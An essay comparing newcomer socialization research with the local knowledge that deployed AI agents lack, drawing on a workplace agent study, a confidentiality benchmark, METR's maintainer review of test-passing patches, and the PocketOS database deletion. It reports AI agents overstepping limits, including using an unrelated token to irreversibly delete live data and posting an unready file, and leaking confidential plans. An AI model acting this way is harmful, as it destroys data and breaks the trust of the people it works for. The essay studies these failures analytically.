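# Organizational Socialization and the Tacit Knowledge That Newly Deployed AI Agents Lack

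## What do new employees learn on the job, and what does an AI agent start without?

Organizational socialization is the process by which a newcomer to an organization becomes a functioning insider, a person who knows how the organization works. Newcomers learn how the work is really done, whose approval counts, and which rules people enforce. Onboarding is the planned part of this process, such as an orientation day or a training course. *New-Employee Organizational Socialization*, a research review by Ellis, Bauer and Erdogan, cites United States labor statistics in which the average person starts a job with a new employer 11.3 times in a lifetime.

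Organizations now also give work to AI agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps by using tools such as search, code or email. Like a newcomer, an agent may be highly competent in general but ignorant of its workplace. The similarity is only partial, and the differences start with how a person stops being new.

### From outsider to insider

Researchers usually divide organizational socialization into stages. *Adjusting to a New Organization* (2008) describes three: anticipatory socialization, encounter, and change and acquisition. A hospital's new purchasing officer, for example, would form expectations before starting, then meet the real job, and then settle in.

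A new employee starts learning before her first day. Earlier jobs, the advertisement and the interview have given her a picture of the work, and it matters whether that picture is right. Ellis and colleagues report that Kammeyer-Mueller and Wanberg studied newcomers to seven organizations and found that those who knew more about the organization before joining later understood their role and tasks better and had fitted into their work group better.

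In the encounter stage that follows, she experiences what the literature calls reality shock. She expected to negotiate with suppliers but spends her first weeks chasing signatures. Orientation gives her codified knowledge, meaning knowledge set down in documents, rules, files or databases, such as the spending limits, the forms and the supplier list. She learns most of the rest from people. According to Ellis and colleagues, Nelson and Quick compared sources of support for newcomers in 1991 and found that dealings with supervisors and colleagues helped most, ahead of formal orientation, training sessions and assigned mentors. Her supervisor tells her which orders come first. Her coworkers show her that the surgical wards phone their orders in and that everybody fills in the form afterwards. A mentor can tell her why the hospital stopped buying from a certain firm. All of this is local knowledge,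 which holds in one organization or team and which she could not have inferred from general competence.

Ellis and colleagues use uncertainty reduction theory to explain why newcomers can learn some things only on the job. The communication scholars Charles Berger and Richard Calabrese proposed the theory in 1975 to explain how strangers get to know each other. People begin with what is visible and only later learn about values, beliefs and attitudes. Similarly, a job applicant can study an organization's public face but can learn its social norms only after joining.

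According to Ellis and colleagues, settling in is most intense before entry and in the first 30 days, and continues through the first year. One study they review found that support from insiders declined after 90 days. By the end of the year, colleagues ask the purchasing officer for her opinion, and she helps teach the next newcomer.

Researchers commonly judge a newcomer's progress by role clarity (knowing what the organization expects), task mastery (being able to do it) and social acceptance (being accepted by colleagues). Capitano, Mishra and colleagues (2022) found in *How long are newcomers new in different occupations?* that task mastery takes longer than the other two across occupations, and that complex work slows all three.

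Much of the evidence on how newcomers adjust bears more on how settled they feel than on how much local knowledge they have, which matters for any comparison with an AI agent. Ellis and colleagues and QIC-WD's *Organizational Socialization*, a summary for workforce managers, use self-efficacy where others use task mastery. Self-efficacy is a newcomer's confidence that she can do the job, and she may be wrong. Both works also include understanding the organization's culture as a sign of adjustment, but QIC-WD notes that studies with separate measures for each sign have typically left culture out.

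### Knowledge that people use and do not write down

Much of what the purchasing officer picks up is tacit knowledge, which people use but have not written down or cannot fully put into words. The term comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist and philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". In his example, a person can pick out a familiar face among a thousand others but usually cannot tell how. The philosophical paper *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* points out that Polanyi's statement is unclear. It could mean that people cannot tell everything they know at one time, or that some of it can never be put into words.

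The sociologist Harry Collins has spent much of his career on that ambiguity. In the 1970s he visited six of the seven British laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser that already worked in American laboratories. No scientist succeeded using written sources alone, without talking to somebody who knew how to build one. Even a scientist with one working laser ran into trouble when he tried to build a second. One cause, discovered later, was the length of the electrical lead at the top of the device. Early builders had made it short because they were copying designs with short leads, without knowing that the length mattered.

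*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that this last detail is hardly knowledge, since nobody knew about the lead. The objection is fair, and it matters in practice because some of what keeps an office running may be habit that no insider could explain, so interviewing them would not reveal it.

In Collins (2010), *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the single idea becomes three: relational, somatic and collective tacit knowledge.

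*Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins's reply to two reviewers of that book, describes relational tacit knowledge as "tacit for no deep reason". Somebody is keeping a secret, or an insider does not realize what the other person needs to hear. At the hospital, every buyer knows that the firm that supplies surgical gloves stops taking orders at noon on Fridays, but the manual omits this because it never occurred to anyone that a colleague might not know. One sentence would be enough to tell a newcomer, but until somebody says it, the newcomer can learn it only through contact with a person who knows, as with the kinds of tacit knowledge that are harder to make explicit. Collins suspects that this is why people confused the three kinds for so long.

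Somatic tacit knowledge is held in the body, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle or type. A skilled typist slows down when she consciously follows the rules she first learned. Collins attributes this to the limits of human bodies rather than to the task itself, since a machine could scan a page and type it out as fast as any person. He therefore holds that somatic knowledge, like relational knowledge, can in principle become explicit. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* disputes this because a typing machine doesn't change how the typist knows where the keys are. Both points can be right. An agent that enters text directly into a form doesn't need a typist's physical skill, but software without a body cannot use a nurse's skill at feeling for a vein.

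Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a community and its practices. A cyclist's balance is somatic, but riding safely in traffic also takes a sense of what other road users expect. In Collins's workplace example, the master baker, machines can do much of the baking but cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. The purchasing officer needs the same kind of knowledge to interpret the word "urgent", which wards put on most of their orders. Experienced buyers can tell which orders cannot wait, and the reactions of wards and colleagues show whether they judged well. If the wards change their habits, the right judgment changes too. Collins claims that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit "as far as we can foresee", meaning that small advances on present knowledge will not be enough. He leaves open that a scientific explanation of social life might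 one day make it possible.

His three kinds are not three sorts of worker. They usually occur together, and a single purchase may draw on all of them.

Being a member of an organization also takes collective knowledge, not just being on the payroll. *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (Collins, 2024) defines a group as people who share tacit knowledge that each had to acquire to become a member. People with brown hair are not a group in this sense. Anyone could pass for one of them under questioning by lying, but it is much harder to pass for a physicist when the questioner is a physicist.

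Collins's most detailed example comes from physics. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) returns to an earlier survey in which Collins sent gravitational wave physicists a paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it, and one respondent called it professionally done, but the physicists still recognized it as fringe work and chose not to pursue it. They had never heard of the journal or the author, and the style and citations looked wrong to them. The survey was small, Collins expected the result, and he compiled the list of reasons partly from his own knowledge of the field. It therefore illustrates, more than it tests, the claim that such judgments develop through talk, mostly spoken, inside closed groups of experts, and that language models "cannot or do not currently access" that talk.

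### What an agent has on its first day

Suppose the hospital puts an AI agent to work in the same purchasing office. It starts with a trained model, a context window, some tools and whatever files somebody has given it.

The model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly one part of the network acts on another. In training, as Collins describes it, the network makes guesses, receives some signal about which were better, and has its weights adjusted to make the better ones more likely. Training ends before the agent goes to work, and the weights then normally stay the same, however many orders the agent handles. The developer may later train and release a new version, and some organizations pay for extra training on their own data.

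An agent begins with far more codified knowledge than any recruit, but nearly all of it is general. Gal Bakal of Yahoo describes this pattern for software in *Knowledge Activation* (2026). Open-source projects tend to have public documentation, and models train largely on open-source code, so such projects are familiar to an agent. A company's deployment procedures, compliance policies and team conventions are private, so more training on public text cannot supply them. Bakal is arguing for a particular way of packaging company knowledge for agents, but this point does not depend on that method.

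Anything else the agent acts on has to pass through the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take into account at once. Bakal notes that windows have grown from thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to millions. They are still limited, and every page about the hospital's rules takes up room the agent could have used for the order at hand. Performance can also decline as the window fills, an effect researchers call context rot. The agent can use tools to search the supplier database or open a mailbox, but what it finds must enter the window before the model can use it.

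A session is one continuous run of an agent, after which the agent keeps nothing unless something is saved for it. Say the agent sends a glove order at two o'clock on a Friday and a buyer tells it about the noon cut-off. The correction stays in the context window for the rest of the session, so the agent can act on it. When the session ends, the order still exists, along with any emails the agent sent and any files it changed, and the software may keep a full log. But the next session starts with the same weights and a new context window, which doesn't contain the correction, the approaches the agent tried and dropped, or any sign that the ward was annoyed.

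An agent can carry information from one session to the next through a context file or agent memory. A context file, which software teams often name AGENTS.md, contains standing instructions and local facts that the agent reads at the start of a task. Agent memory consists of notes, records or rules saved outside the model and retrieved in later sessions. In both cases, software loads some of the stored text into the model's context window. A fact about Friday orders, for example, helps only if a person or program wrote it down, kept it and loaded it at the right moment.

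Bakal calls the parallel between such an agent and a newly hired engineer "structural, not metaphorical". Both guess at a convention, get it wrong, take up a senior colleague's time with the correction, and then run into the next unknown rule. This seems right as a description of the first day, but the parallel breaks down over time because the engineer, unlike the agent, learns from each correction.

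| | New employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| What persists from one day to the next | Memories, habits, skills and relationships | Unchanged weights, plus any saved files |
| What it absorbs without teaching | Much of what happens nearby, such as tone of voice and who defers to whom | Nothing beyond what enters the context window |
| What a correction does | Changes how the person acts later, though people forget | Guides the agent until the session ends, and afterwards only through a saved note |
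| Who remembers the correction | The newcomer, the person who made it, and often bystanders | The person who made it; a file may record it |

The gaps in the table may differ in kind. A gap is missing text if somebody could write down what the agent lacks, load it into its context window, and see the agent do as well as an insider. It is missing experience if what the agent lacks comes only from doing the work many times and living with the results. It is missing membership if it depends on having a place among people who accept, correct and rely on one another. Which gaps are missing text, and which are missing experience or membership?

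## Which parts of what newcomers learn can be put into text?

Researchers have made several lists of what newcomers learn. For each item, we can ask whether a sentence in a file would be enough to teach it.

### Lists of what there is to learn

The best-known list of what newcomers learn has six areas: performance proficiency (knowing how to do the job well), people, politics, language, organizational goals and values, and history. In *Organizational Socialization: Its Content and Consequences*, Chao, O'Leary-Kelly and colleagues (1994) developed a questionnaire on these areas from earlier theories of socialization. They analyzed data from 594 full-time professionals using factor analysis, which groups questions whose answers rise and fall together, and the results supported the six areas.

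Answers in all six areas differed between people who had stayed in their jobs, those who had changed jobs within the organization, and those who had moved to a new employer. What people had learned in these areas also accounted for more of the variation in career outcomes than length of service did. Changes in people's scores over one, two and three years went together with changes in their careers. The cause could run both ways, since a promotion, for example, gives a person a better view of the organization's politics.

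Haueter, Macan and Winter (2003), in *Measurement of newcomer socialization*, objected that this questionnaire mixed the organization and the work group. Its history area covered both, though a person can know the history of one without the other. They also objected that it dealt almost entirely with facts and hardly at all with how to behave, and that it confused understanding a job with performing it well.

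Their replacement has 35 statements about the organization, the work group and the task, and respondents rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. At each level, some statements concern facts and others concern behavior. For example, one is about understanding the organization's goals, and another is about knowing how to act to fit in with its values. This distinction matters for an agent because a goal is easier to write down than how people pursue it.

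Haueter and colleagues gave the final version of the questionnaire to 320 new hires at a financial institution, a brewery and a computer support company. At the financial institution and the computer support company, newcomers who rated their own knowledge higher were also more satisfied and more committed (correlations between 0.38 and 0.54). The brewery did not supply these data. Supervisors' ratings of the newcomers' performance were almost unrelated to the newcomers' answers (correlations between −0.08 and 0.03). Haueter and colleagues suggest that supervisors had seen too little of the newcomers, who had been there for 2.4 months on average, or had rated them leniently. They point to a 1998 study by Bauer and Green that found a link after nine months.

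The newcomers may also have overrated themselves, since their average rating on statements about the work group and the task was already about 6 out of 7. Such ratings would be even less reliable for an agent, because a model can generate a 7 for any statement. The lists are therefore more useful for deciding what to tell an agent than for testing what it knows.

Klein and Heuser (2008), in *The learning of socialization content*, expanded the list of areas and added that newcomers must learn each one at several levels, such as the job, the work group and the whole organization. Newcomers also learn over several months, and timing matters differently for different areas. An organization-wide handbook that an agent reads at the start of every session covers only one of these levels and delivers everything at once.

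Some lists of what newcomers learn include things that are not knowledge. Taormina and Bauer (2000) surveyed 324 American and 198 Hong Kong employees on training, understanding of the job, coworker support and future prospects within the company. A file can describe coworker support and future prospects but can't provide them.

Most studies of the effects of socialization measure adjustment instead of these areas, and QIC-WD notes that the lists need more study. *New Horizons for Newcomer Organizational Socialization* (Bauer, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025), a meta-analysis of 183 studies of newcomer adjustment, reports a criticism of uncertainty reduction theory: information alone does not explain why colleagues accept newcomers or why newcomers feel that they fit in. It also cites a 2023 meta-analysis by Zhao and colleagues, in which seeking information and feedback was more strongly related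 to role clarity and task mastery, while building relationships was more strongly related to social integration. If the same holds for agents, good files could tell an agent what a team expects without making it a member of the team.

### What a model brings from training

An agent, like a person, already knows something about most of these areas before it starts. Anticipatory socialization means learning a role before entering it. The idea goes back to a 1949 study of the United States military, which found that privates who modeled their attitudes and behavior on officers' were more likely to be promoted. The communication scholar Fredric Jablin later distinguished vocational anticipatory socialization, which prepares a person for a kind of work, from organizational anticipatory socialization, which gives them expectations of a particular employer.

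Training a language model resembles vocational preparation on a very large scale. The textbook chapter *9.3 Socializing* lists earlier jobs, such as grocery store cashier, as one source of this preparation. The hospital's purchasing officer may have had two or three such jobs, while a model has trained on text about a huge range of occupations.

Both kinds of preparation favor some kinds of work over others. The same chapter criticizes the American educational system for steering students toward occupations that require advanced degrees, which 70 percent of the population will not attain. A model's training favors work that people write about in public.

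A newly deployed model has almost no organizational preparation. The purchasing officer met her future supervisor at the interview, and the privates could watch their officers every day, but the model has had no such contact.

A model therefore brings general norms to a job, like warning people before missing a deadline, but lacks the local ones, which may contradict them. Most offices would want a buyer to confirm a phone order by email. Suppose the surgical wards in this hospital take such an email as a sign that something has gone wrong with the order. An agent that follows the general norm will send the email as a courtesy and alarm the wards, and it will do this more consistently the better it has learned the norm.

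Tests of social judgment mostly measure general norms. Researchers can ask many people how appropriate an action is in an everyday situation, such as eating during a job interview, and check how closely a model predicts the average answer. The situational judgment tests that employers use in hiring describe a problem at work and offer several responses, and experts often decide which is best. Both designs reward agreement with a broad consensus. Since applicants take the hiring tests before they join, the questions can't fairly depend on what only insiders know. A model could therefore answer every question correctly and still break the norms of a particular workplace.

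A test of local knowledge would need questions that competent outsiders get wrong. Researchers could collect real messages from one team and have several insiders independently explain what each message requires. They could then give the messages to experienced people from other organizations and to the agent. The agent's accuracy on messages that insiders interpret alike and outsiders misread would measure its local knowledge. If the insiders disagree about a message, there may be no settled norm for the agent to learn. The answers would apply only to that team, and researchers would have to update them as its habits changed.

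### The six areas in one office

How far text can replace experience in each of Chao's areas depends on what records exist, whether they are reliable, whether the organization lets an agent read them, and what people leave out of them.

Performance proficiency is the best-documented part of what newcomers learn. The hospital's purchasing system contains the forms, the spending limits and every past order. It rejects incorrectly completed forms, which keeps this part of the record fairly accurate. The agent needs access to the system to do any work. The records cover judgment less well. Haueter's questionnaire includes knowing which tasks have priority and when to inform the supervisor, for instance weekly or close to deadlines. The order history shows which order a buyer handled first, but not why.

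The obvious record of people is the staff directory, which lists names and job titles but goes out of date when people move and doesn't show who is good at what. Staff appraisals might help, but the hospital has good reason to keep them from an agent, especially if an outside company runs the model. Chao's questionnaire also covered how far a person has become part of the group. Haueter and colleagues left this out of their own questionnaire because they consider it a result of socialization. No file can bring it about either, because an agent could have a complete list of who gets on with whom and still find that nobody in the office will do it a favor.

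Politics is harder to record because people have reasons not to write it down. The organization chart shows the chain of command, but not who is influential. Suppose the chief surgeon has no formal say over suppliers, yet no buyer would change the glove contract without talking to him. A buyer could explain this in one sentence, but few would put it in a shared file, because the chief surgeon might read it. In Collins's terms, this is relational tacit knowledge, which could be written down but isn't. Private messages and closed meetings contain better evidence, but a hospital is unlikely to give an agent access to them. Even a frank memo would not give the agent influence of its own. A senior buyer may be able to change the surgeon's mind because he has trusted her advice for years.

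Language is the easiest area to improve. Acronyms and nicknames fit in a glossary, few of them are confidential, and the model already knows most of the professional vocabulary from training. But insiders list the words that look strange and tend to leave out ordinary words with a local meaning, such as "urgent" on the wards' orders, because these look normal to them.

An agent can easily read the hospital's published goals and values, but they are little help when two goals conflict, such as when cheaper gloves would arrive a week later. Organizations also leave out some of their firmer rules. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 context files in which only 14.5 percent specified governance and security constraints. In Haueter's first study, answers about acting in line with the organization's values correlated more strongly with answers about the work group than with answers about the organization.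 The connection was weak, and Haueter and colleagues reworded the statement about values, but the result suggests that people may learn what the values require mainly from their own team.

Some of the hospital's history is in its annual reports and contract files. These may show that it stopped buying from a certain firm, but the reason may be in a confidential legal file or only in somebody's memory. Official histories also tend to leave out failures, which are often what a newcomer most needs to know about. Unlike a feeling for priorities, the reason for an old decision can usually be written down in a paragraph, as long as the hospital asks someone who remembers it before that person leaves.

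The table gives an estimate for each area in an office like this one. An organization that keeps better notes would do better.

| Area | Where a record exists | Reliability of the record | Access for an agent | What usually stays unrecorded | Can text close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance proficiency | Procedures, forms, past orders | Good for steps, poor for priorities | Usually allowed | What can wait, and what is good enough | Mostly, for routine work; the rest takes experience |
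| People | Directory, organization chart, appraisals | Good for titles until people move | Directory yes, appraisals rarely | Who is good at what, who will help | Partly; relationships take membership |
| Politics | Organization chart, approval limits, minutes | Good for formal authority, misleading on influence | Private messages and closed meetings rarely | Who can block a decision, and how to persuade them | Least of the six; much depends on membership |
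| Language | Glossaries, emails, order notes | Good for acronyms | Usually allowed | Ordinary words with local meanings | Largely, if an outsider helps to find the words |
| Goals and values | Mission statement, strategy, budget | Accurate on stated aims, vague on conflicts | Usually allowed | Which goal gives way | Partly; trade-offs take experience |
| History | Annual reports, contract files, minutes | Good for dates, patchy for reasons | Legal and personnel files rarely | Why people made a decision | Largely, while someone remembers |

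### "The report is due Friday"

One short instruction can involve several of these areas. On Monday, the head of purchasing writes to the agent that the spending report is due Friday. Everyone in the office knows this means Thursday noon, because the finance director reads the report on Thursday afternoon to prepare for a Friday morning meeting. The agent follows the general norm that "due Friday" means by the end of that working day, and delivers a complete and accurate report at three o'clock on Friday, after the meeting.

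The team could prevent this with one sentence in its context file saying that reports due Friday must reach the finance director by noon on Thursday. It is harder to realize that the sentence is missing than to write it. If the head of purchasing listed the office's conventions, she would probably skip this one, because she has always said "Friday" and people have always understood her. The agent could find a clue in the dates of earlier reports, but it would need a reason to check them.

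The new sentence could also cause mistakes. For example, the agent might rush a safety report that goes to a different committee and really is due on Friday. The file would be better if it included the reason for the rule, which is that the finance director needs Thursday afternoon to read the report before the Friday meeting. The agent could then work out that the deadline moves with the meeting and that a report for another reader may have a different deadline.

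Suppose it is eleven o'clock on Thursday and one ward has not sent its figures. A buyer could send the report with a gap, include a labeled estimate, or ask for another hour. An experienced buyer knows that this director will forgive a late report but gets angry when a figure changes afterwards. Somebody could add that to the file too, but the next problem will be slightly different, and a buyer who has dealt with the director for years will know better what to do than one who has read the notes.

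Getting the extra hour also depends on who asks. The director's assistant gives it to the purchasing officer, who has been reliable for two years and stayed late last month to help her with an audit. The agent can make the request in the same words, but the assistant owes it nothing and has no reason yet to trust that the report will arrive at one o'clock.

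## What mistakes do agents make when they lack local knowledge?

The spending report was complete and accurate, but it reached the finance director too late. A capable buyer in her first week would probably have sent it at the same hour, so the mistake came from missing local knowledge. If the agent had instead emailed the hospital's spending figures to a supplier, ignorance of the office's unwritten habits would not explain the mistake, because a buyer from any other hospital would know not to do that.

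One way to tell whether missing local knowledge explains a mistake is to ask whether a competent outsider would have made it too. This outsider has the skills the work requires and the same instructions, files and tools as the agent, but has never worked in the organization. If she would probably make the mistake too, missing local knowledge is enough to explain it. If she would avoid it, the agent lacked something general, such as skill, discretion or restraint, and more local facts may not help. Occasionally an insider would have made the mistake as well, in which case nobody in the organization had the knowledge to pass on.

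### An agent in more than 20 teams

*Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of the mistakes agents make in a real workplace when they lack local knowledge. The paper covers Team Agent, which more than 20 teams at a large technology company used over five months. The teams included researchers, product developers and technical support staff. Team Agent produced over 11,000 responses. It had its own account, like an employee, and teams could give it access to their chats, documents, code and bug tracker. It could also act without being asked, for example by reporting a bug, creating a document or proposing a meeting.

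The researchers then interviewed 17 users from 11 teams. The mistakes these users described involved four things insiders know: which documents count, who does what, who may see what, and what colleagues mean by what they say.

Team Agent treated every file in a shared folder as equally current and authoritative. It quoted old or speculative notes in live discussions as if they settled the matter. When the team revised a document, Team Agent reported the difference between the versions as a contradiction. One user described coming in to find that it had left a mass of comments demanding corrections, which took up part of the morning for many developers.

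It also misjudged people's roles. In one team it tagged a vice president in 16 separate engineering bugs. The vice president had some connection to the work, but fixing bugs was not part of the job.

One user had an unfinished poster in the team's folder. When a colleague asked how it was going, the user answered that it looked good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Team Agent then posted a link to it. The folder's permissions allowed this, but the user did not want anybody to see the poster yet.

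The developers had tried to prevent one type of unwanted sharing with a fixed rule that kept anything a user told Team Agent privately out of its group conversations. The rule protected confidences but made the agent less useful. One user pointed out that people tell a program manager things in private so that she can take them into account in the group without repeating them. Another said that even engineers sometimes could not tell which information should stay inside the team.

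In the chats, Team Agent responded better to how much people said than to what they meant. It usefully suggested a meeting to end a long exchange, and it asked two people who were dominating a channel of 1,500 members to move to a side thread. But it also offered to arrange a meeting between people who were debating productively and wanted to continue. Such an offer is awkward because someone then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague that neither of them requested. It also took a sarcastic joke seriously and privately objected to the language.

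An agent's emoji reaction could mislead people because colleagues often use an emoji to show that they have seen a request or are handling it. One user found that when Team Agent reacted to a call for help, other people said nothing because they assumed somebody was dealing with the problem.

The table applies the outsider test to these mistakes. Its answers are estimates because nobody gave newly hired people the same chats and folders for comparison.

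| Mistake | What Team Agent lacked | Would a competent outsider have made it? |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting old notes as current | Which notes the team had abandoned | Quite possibly, though she might check the date or ask |
| Reporting revisions as contradictions | How people normally revise documents | Probably not |
| Tagging a vice president in 16 bugs | Who handles bugs in this team | Perhaps once, but hardly 16 times |
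| Sharing the unfinished poster | The author's wish to wait | Probably not, since the author's reply gave a hint |
| Offering to settle a healthy debate | How this team argues | She might misread the debate but would rarely step in |
| Objecting to a sarcastic joke | This team's sense of humor | She might miss the joke but would rarely complain |

Only the first mistake is a clear case of missing local knowledge. In the last two, an outsider might know as little as the agent without causing the same trouble, because she would know she was new and spend a few weeks watching how her colleagues argue before trying to manage them. Team Agent's developers had built it to step in, and Qadri and colleagues found that this readiness to act led to both its greatest successes, such as finding obscure bugs, and its worst failures.

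The study cannot show how common these mistakes were. It relies on what 17 people remembered, and the researchers did not count errors in the 11,000 responses. They deliberately chose users with positive and negative opinions, so the proportion of complaints among them cannot be generalized to other users. Eleven of the 17 were software engineers, and eight had used Team Agent for a month or less. All worked at one company where people are used to trying new AI.

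Team Agent's developers are co-authors of the paper, but the researchers who ran the interviews had no part in designing Team Agent, and they controlled the recruitment and analysis. The developers saw only the findings and anonymized quotations, and they reviewed the finished paper. The researchers and developers worked for the same organization, which could have made some users more careful about what they said, but the interviews still contain plenty of criticism.

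### What agents disclose inside a company

To measure how often agents share information they shouldn't, researchers must first decide what each recipient should see. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few benchmarks that test the conditions inside an organization, and it focuses on confidential information. In each of its 125 simulated cases, an employee asks an agent to send a message to a superior, a subordinate, a colleague, someone elsewhere in the organization or someone outside it.

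The agent first searches the employee's emails, chats and notes. In the standard version, it can find four items that the recipient needs and four that the recipient should not see. The employee's instruction does not specify which items to include. A language model, GPT-5.2, simulates the office software and checks the agent's final message for each item.

Fu and colleagues tested nine models and measured the violation rate, the share of cases in which a model's message disclosed at least one sensitive item. It ranged from 15.8 percent for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.9 percent for Grok-3. But DeepSeek-R1's messages contained only 53 percent of the information that recipients needed, while GPT-5's contained 93 percent, with a violation rate of 27.8 percent. Across the models, messages to superiors disclosed more than messages to subordinates, and messages to people outside the company generally disclosed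 less than internal ones.

In one case, a procurement manager asks the agent to negotiate a discount on software licenses. To argue for a better price, the agent emails the supplier that the company is planning an acquisition, which could raise the number of licenses from 400 to about 560. The information is relevant to the negotiation, but it comes from a confidential strategy memo for the company's board.

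A competent outsider would almost certainly have left it out, because an experienced buyer knows that an unannounced acquisition is confidential without knowing this company's habits. The same is true of most of the benchmark, judging by how Fu and colleagues checked it. Three office workers judged a sample of 25 cases without seeing the intended answers. The companies were fictional, so the workers had no inside knowledge of them, yet they agreed with the intended answers 82.5 to 95 percent of the time. CI-Work therefore mainly measures whether a model applies general professional norms while working on a task.

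An agent could do well on CI-Work and still share the poster, since only its author knew for certain that it wasn't ready. The violation rates also aren't predictions for a real office. Fu and colleagues chose half of the items to be sensitive, relevant and tempting, which makes a violation more likely than in ordinary work. However, the automatic judge missed some disclosures that people noticed.

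Reminders helped only a little. When Fu and colleagues told GPT-5 to withhold sensitive information, its violation rate fell from 27.8 to 21.3 percent, but its messages included 81 percent of the necessary information, down from 93 percent. When they asked it to reason about the sender, the recipient and each item, its violation rate was 22.1 percent and its messages included 85 percent of the necessary information.

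When the employee stressed that the message should include all relevant context, GPT-5 disclosed more of the sensitive items and slightly less of what the recipient needed. People in offices often ask for thorough work, and their colleagues understand that the request doesn't cover confidential information such as the board's plans.

### Code that passes its tests

Software allows a more direct comparison with insiders, because the maintainers who look after a project's code decide which changes to accept. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, describes an experiment of this kind in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). The experiment used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which AI models try to fix real problems in public software projects and automatic tests grade each fix. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296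 patches (proposed changes to code) that five AI models had written for 95 problems. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68 percent of them. Because judgments vary this much even among insiders, METR measured the models against 68 percent instead of 100. If maintainers approved 34 percent of a model's patches, its adjusted score was 50 percent.

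On average, the models' adjusted scores were about 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when automatic tests did. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests. Some rejected patches did not fix the problem or broke other code. Others had poor code quality, such as not following the project's standards.

METR's code quality category includes failures to follow a project's standards, which look most like missing local knowledge, but it also includes clumsy or long-winded code, which a good programmer would avoid anywhere. METR found that Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality. Both models had the same tasks, so at least some of Claude 4 Opus's weakness was probably a lack of general skill.

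METR could have settled more of this by asking skilled programmers who had never worked on these projects to write patches under the same conditions, then sending those patches to the same maintainers. The human patches in the experiment don't provide that comparison, because human contributors usually revise their work after reviewers comment, while each model had one attempt. METR warns against reading the result as a fixed limit on what agents can do, and thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems with code quality and project standards. The most recent model it tested was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and newer ones may do better.

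These were also public projects, which models tend to know from training. At a company with private code, the gap between passing the tests and satisfying the insiders could be larger.

A task may leave out information that an agent needs. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise*, a review of coding benchmarks, notes that these tasks come from problems and patches that people often discussed at length. As a result, the description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. A test may check for a detail that the maintainers settled in conversation but the description omits. A competent outsider with only the description would fail that test too, so the fix is to add the detail to the description or correct the test.

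Missing project knowledge may also help explain why, in a 2025 METR study, open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, even though the best models of the time could solve 40 to 52 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR suggests that the gap between passing tests and satisfying maintainers makes the slowdown slightly less surprising. A developer who knows a project well has to find and fix whatever the AI got wrong about it, and she might have been quicker writing the code herself. This explanation is plausible, but the maintainers' reviews do not test it.

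Comparing agents' speed with people's raises a similar difficulty. A newcomer to a project spends part of her time learning where things are and how the parts fit together, while a maintainer can start at once. If a benchmark takes its human times from skilled newcomers, an agent that matches them may still be much slower than a maintainer. METR asked its maintainers to estimate how long each patch would take them to write from scratch, so its estimates are not interchangeable with newcomers' times.

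### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations and customers. An AI coding agent deleted its main database on April 24, 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was Cursor, running the model Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published an account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, about 30 hours later.

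According to Crane, the agent was working on a routine task in staging, a copy of the system that developers use for testing. It ran into a problem with its login details and tried to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at the hosting company Railway. To do this, it used a token, a password that lets one program give commands to another, which it had found in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also gave full control over the company's Railway account. The agent deleted the volume, which contained the live data, with a single command.

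The deletion took nine seconds and appeared to destroy the backups too. PocketOS restored a three-month-old copy, and Crane spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. Mahmoud Abdelwahab later reported in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, written for Railway, that the company had recovered all the data.

*The missing link in autonomous decision-making*, an article from the consultancy Thoughtworks, presents the incident as an example of missing context, because the agent did not know that the token gave access to live systems. This is partly right, since the agent might not have deleted the volume if someone had written in its files that the volume held live data. But Crane, an insider, says he didn't know how much power the token had either, so better onboarding could not have supplied that fact.

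Other relevant facts were public. In a support thread from the same month, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee told another customer that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent, and quoted technical documentation that said so. After the event, Crane found a similar warning about backups in Railway's documentation. An agent could have read both without knowing anything about PocketOS.

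A competent contractor on her first day, with the same task, files and tools, wouldn't know whether the test system shared storage with the live one. Her ignorance of the company's setup would be a reason to go more slowly. When the login failed, she could report it. When she found a token in an unrelated file, she would have reason to ask what it was for and whether she could use it. Before deleting any storage, she would check what was on it. Each of these steps would have prevented the loss, and none requires local knowledge.

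By this test, the main cause was overreach. Missing local knowledge made the consequences worse, since the same command would have done far less harm on data that really was test data. Even then, the agent would have taken an unrequested action, using a token nobody had given it for that purpose.

When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it answered that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and that it had broken the rules in its instructions. Crane calls this a confession, but a language model generates such an explanation after the event, and the explanation can be plausible without describing what produced the action. The command itself is better evidence, and Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) confirms that the agent used a token it had found on a developer's machine, which gave access to the whole account.

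The two companies still disagree about whether customers could limit what a token could do. Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to do so. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating one did not make the choice obvious. Railway now keeps volumes deleted in this way recoverable for 48 hours, which would protect a customer from a careless contractor as well as from an agent.

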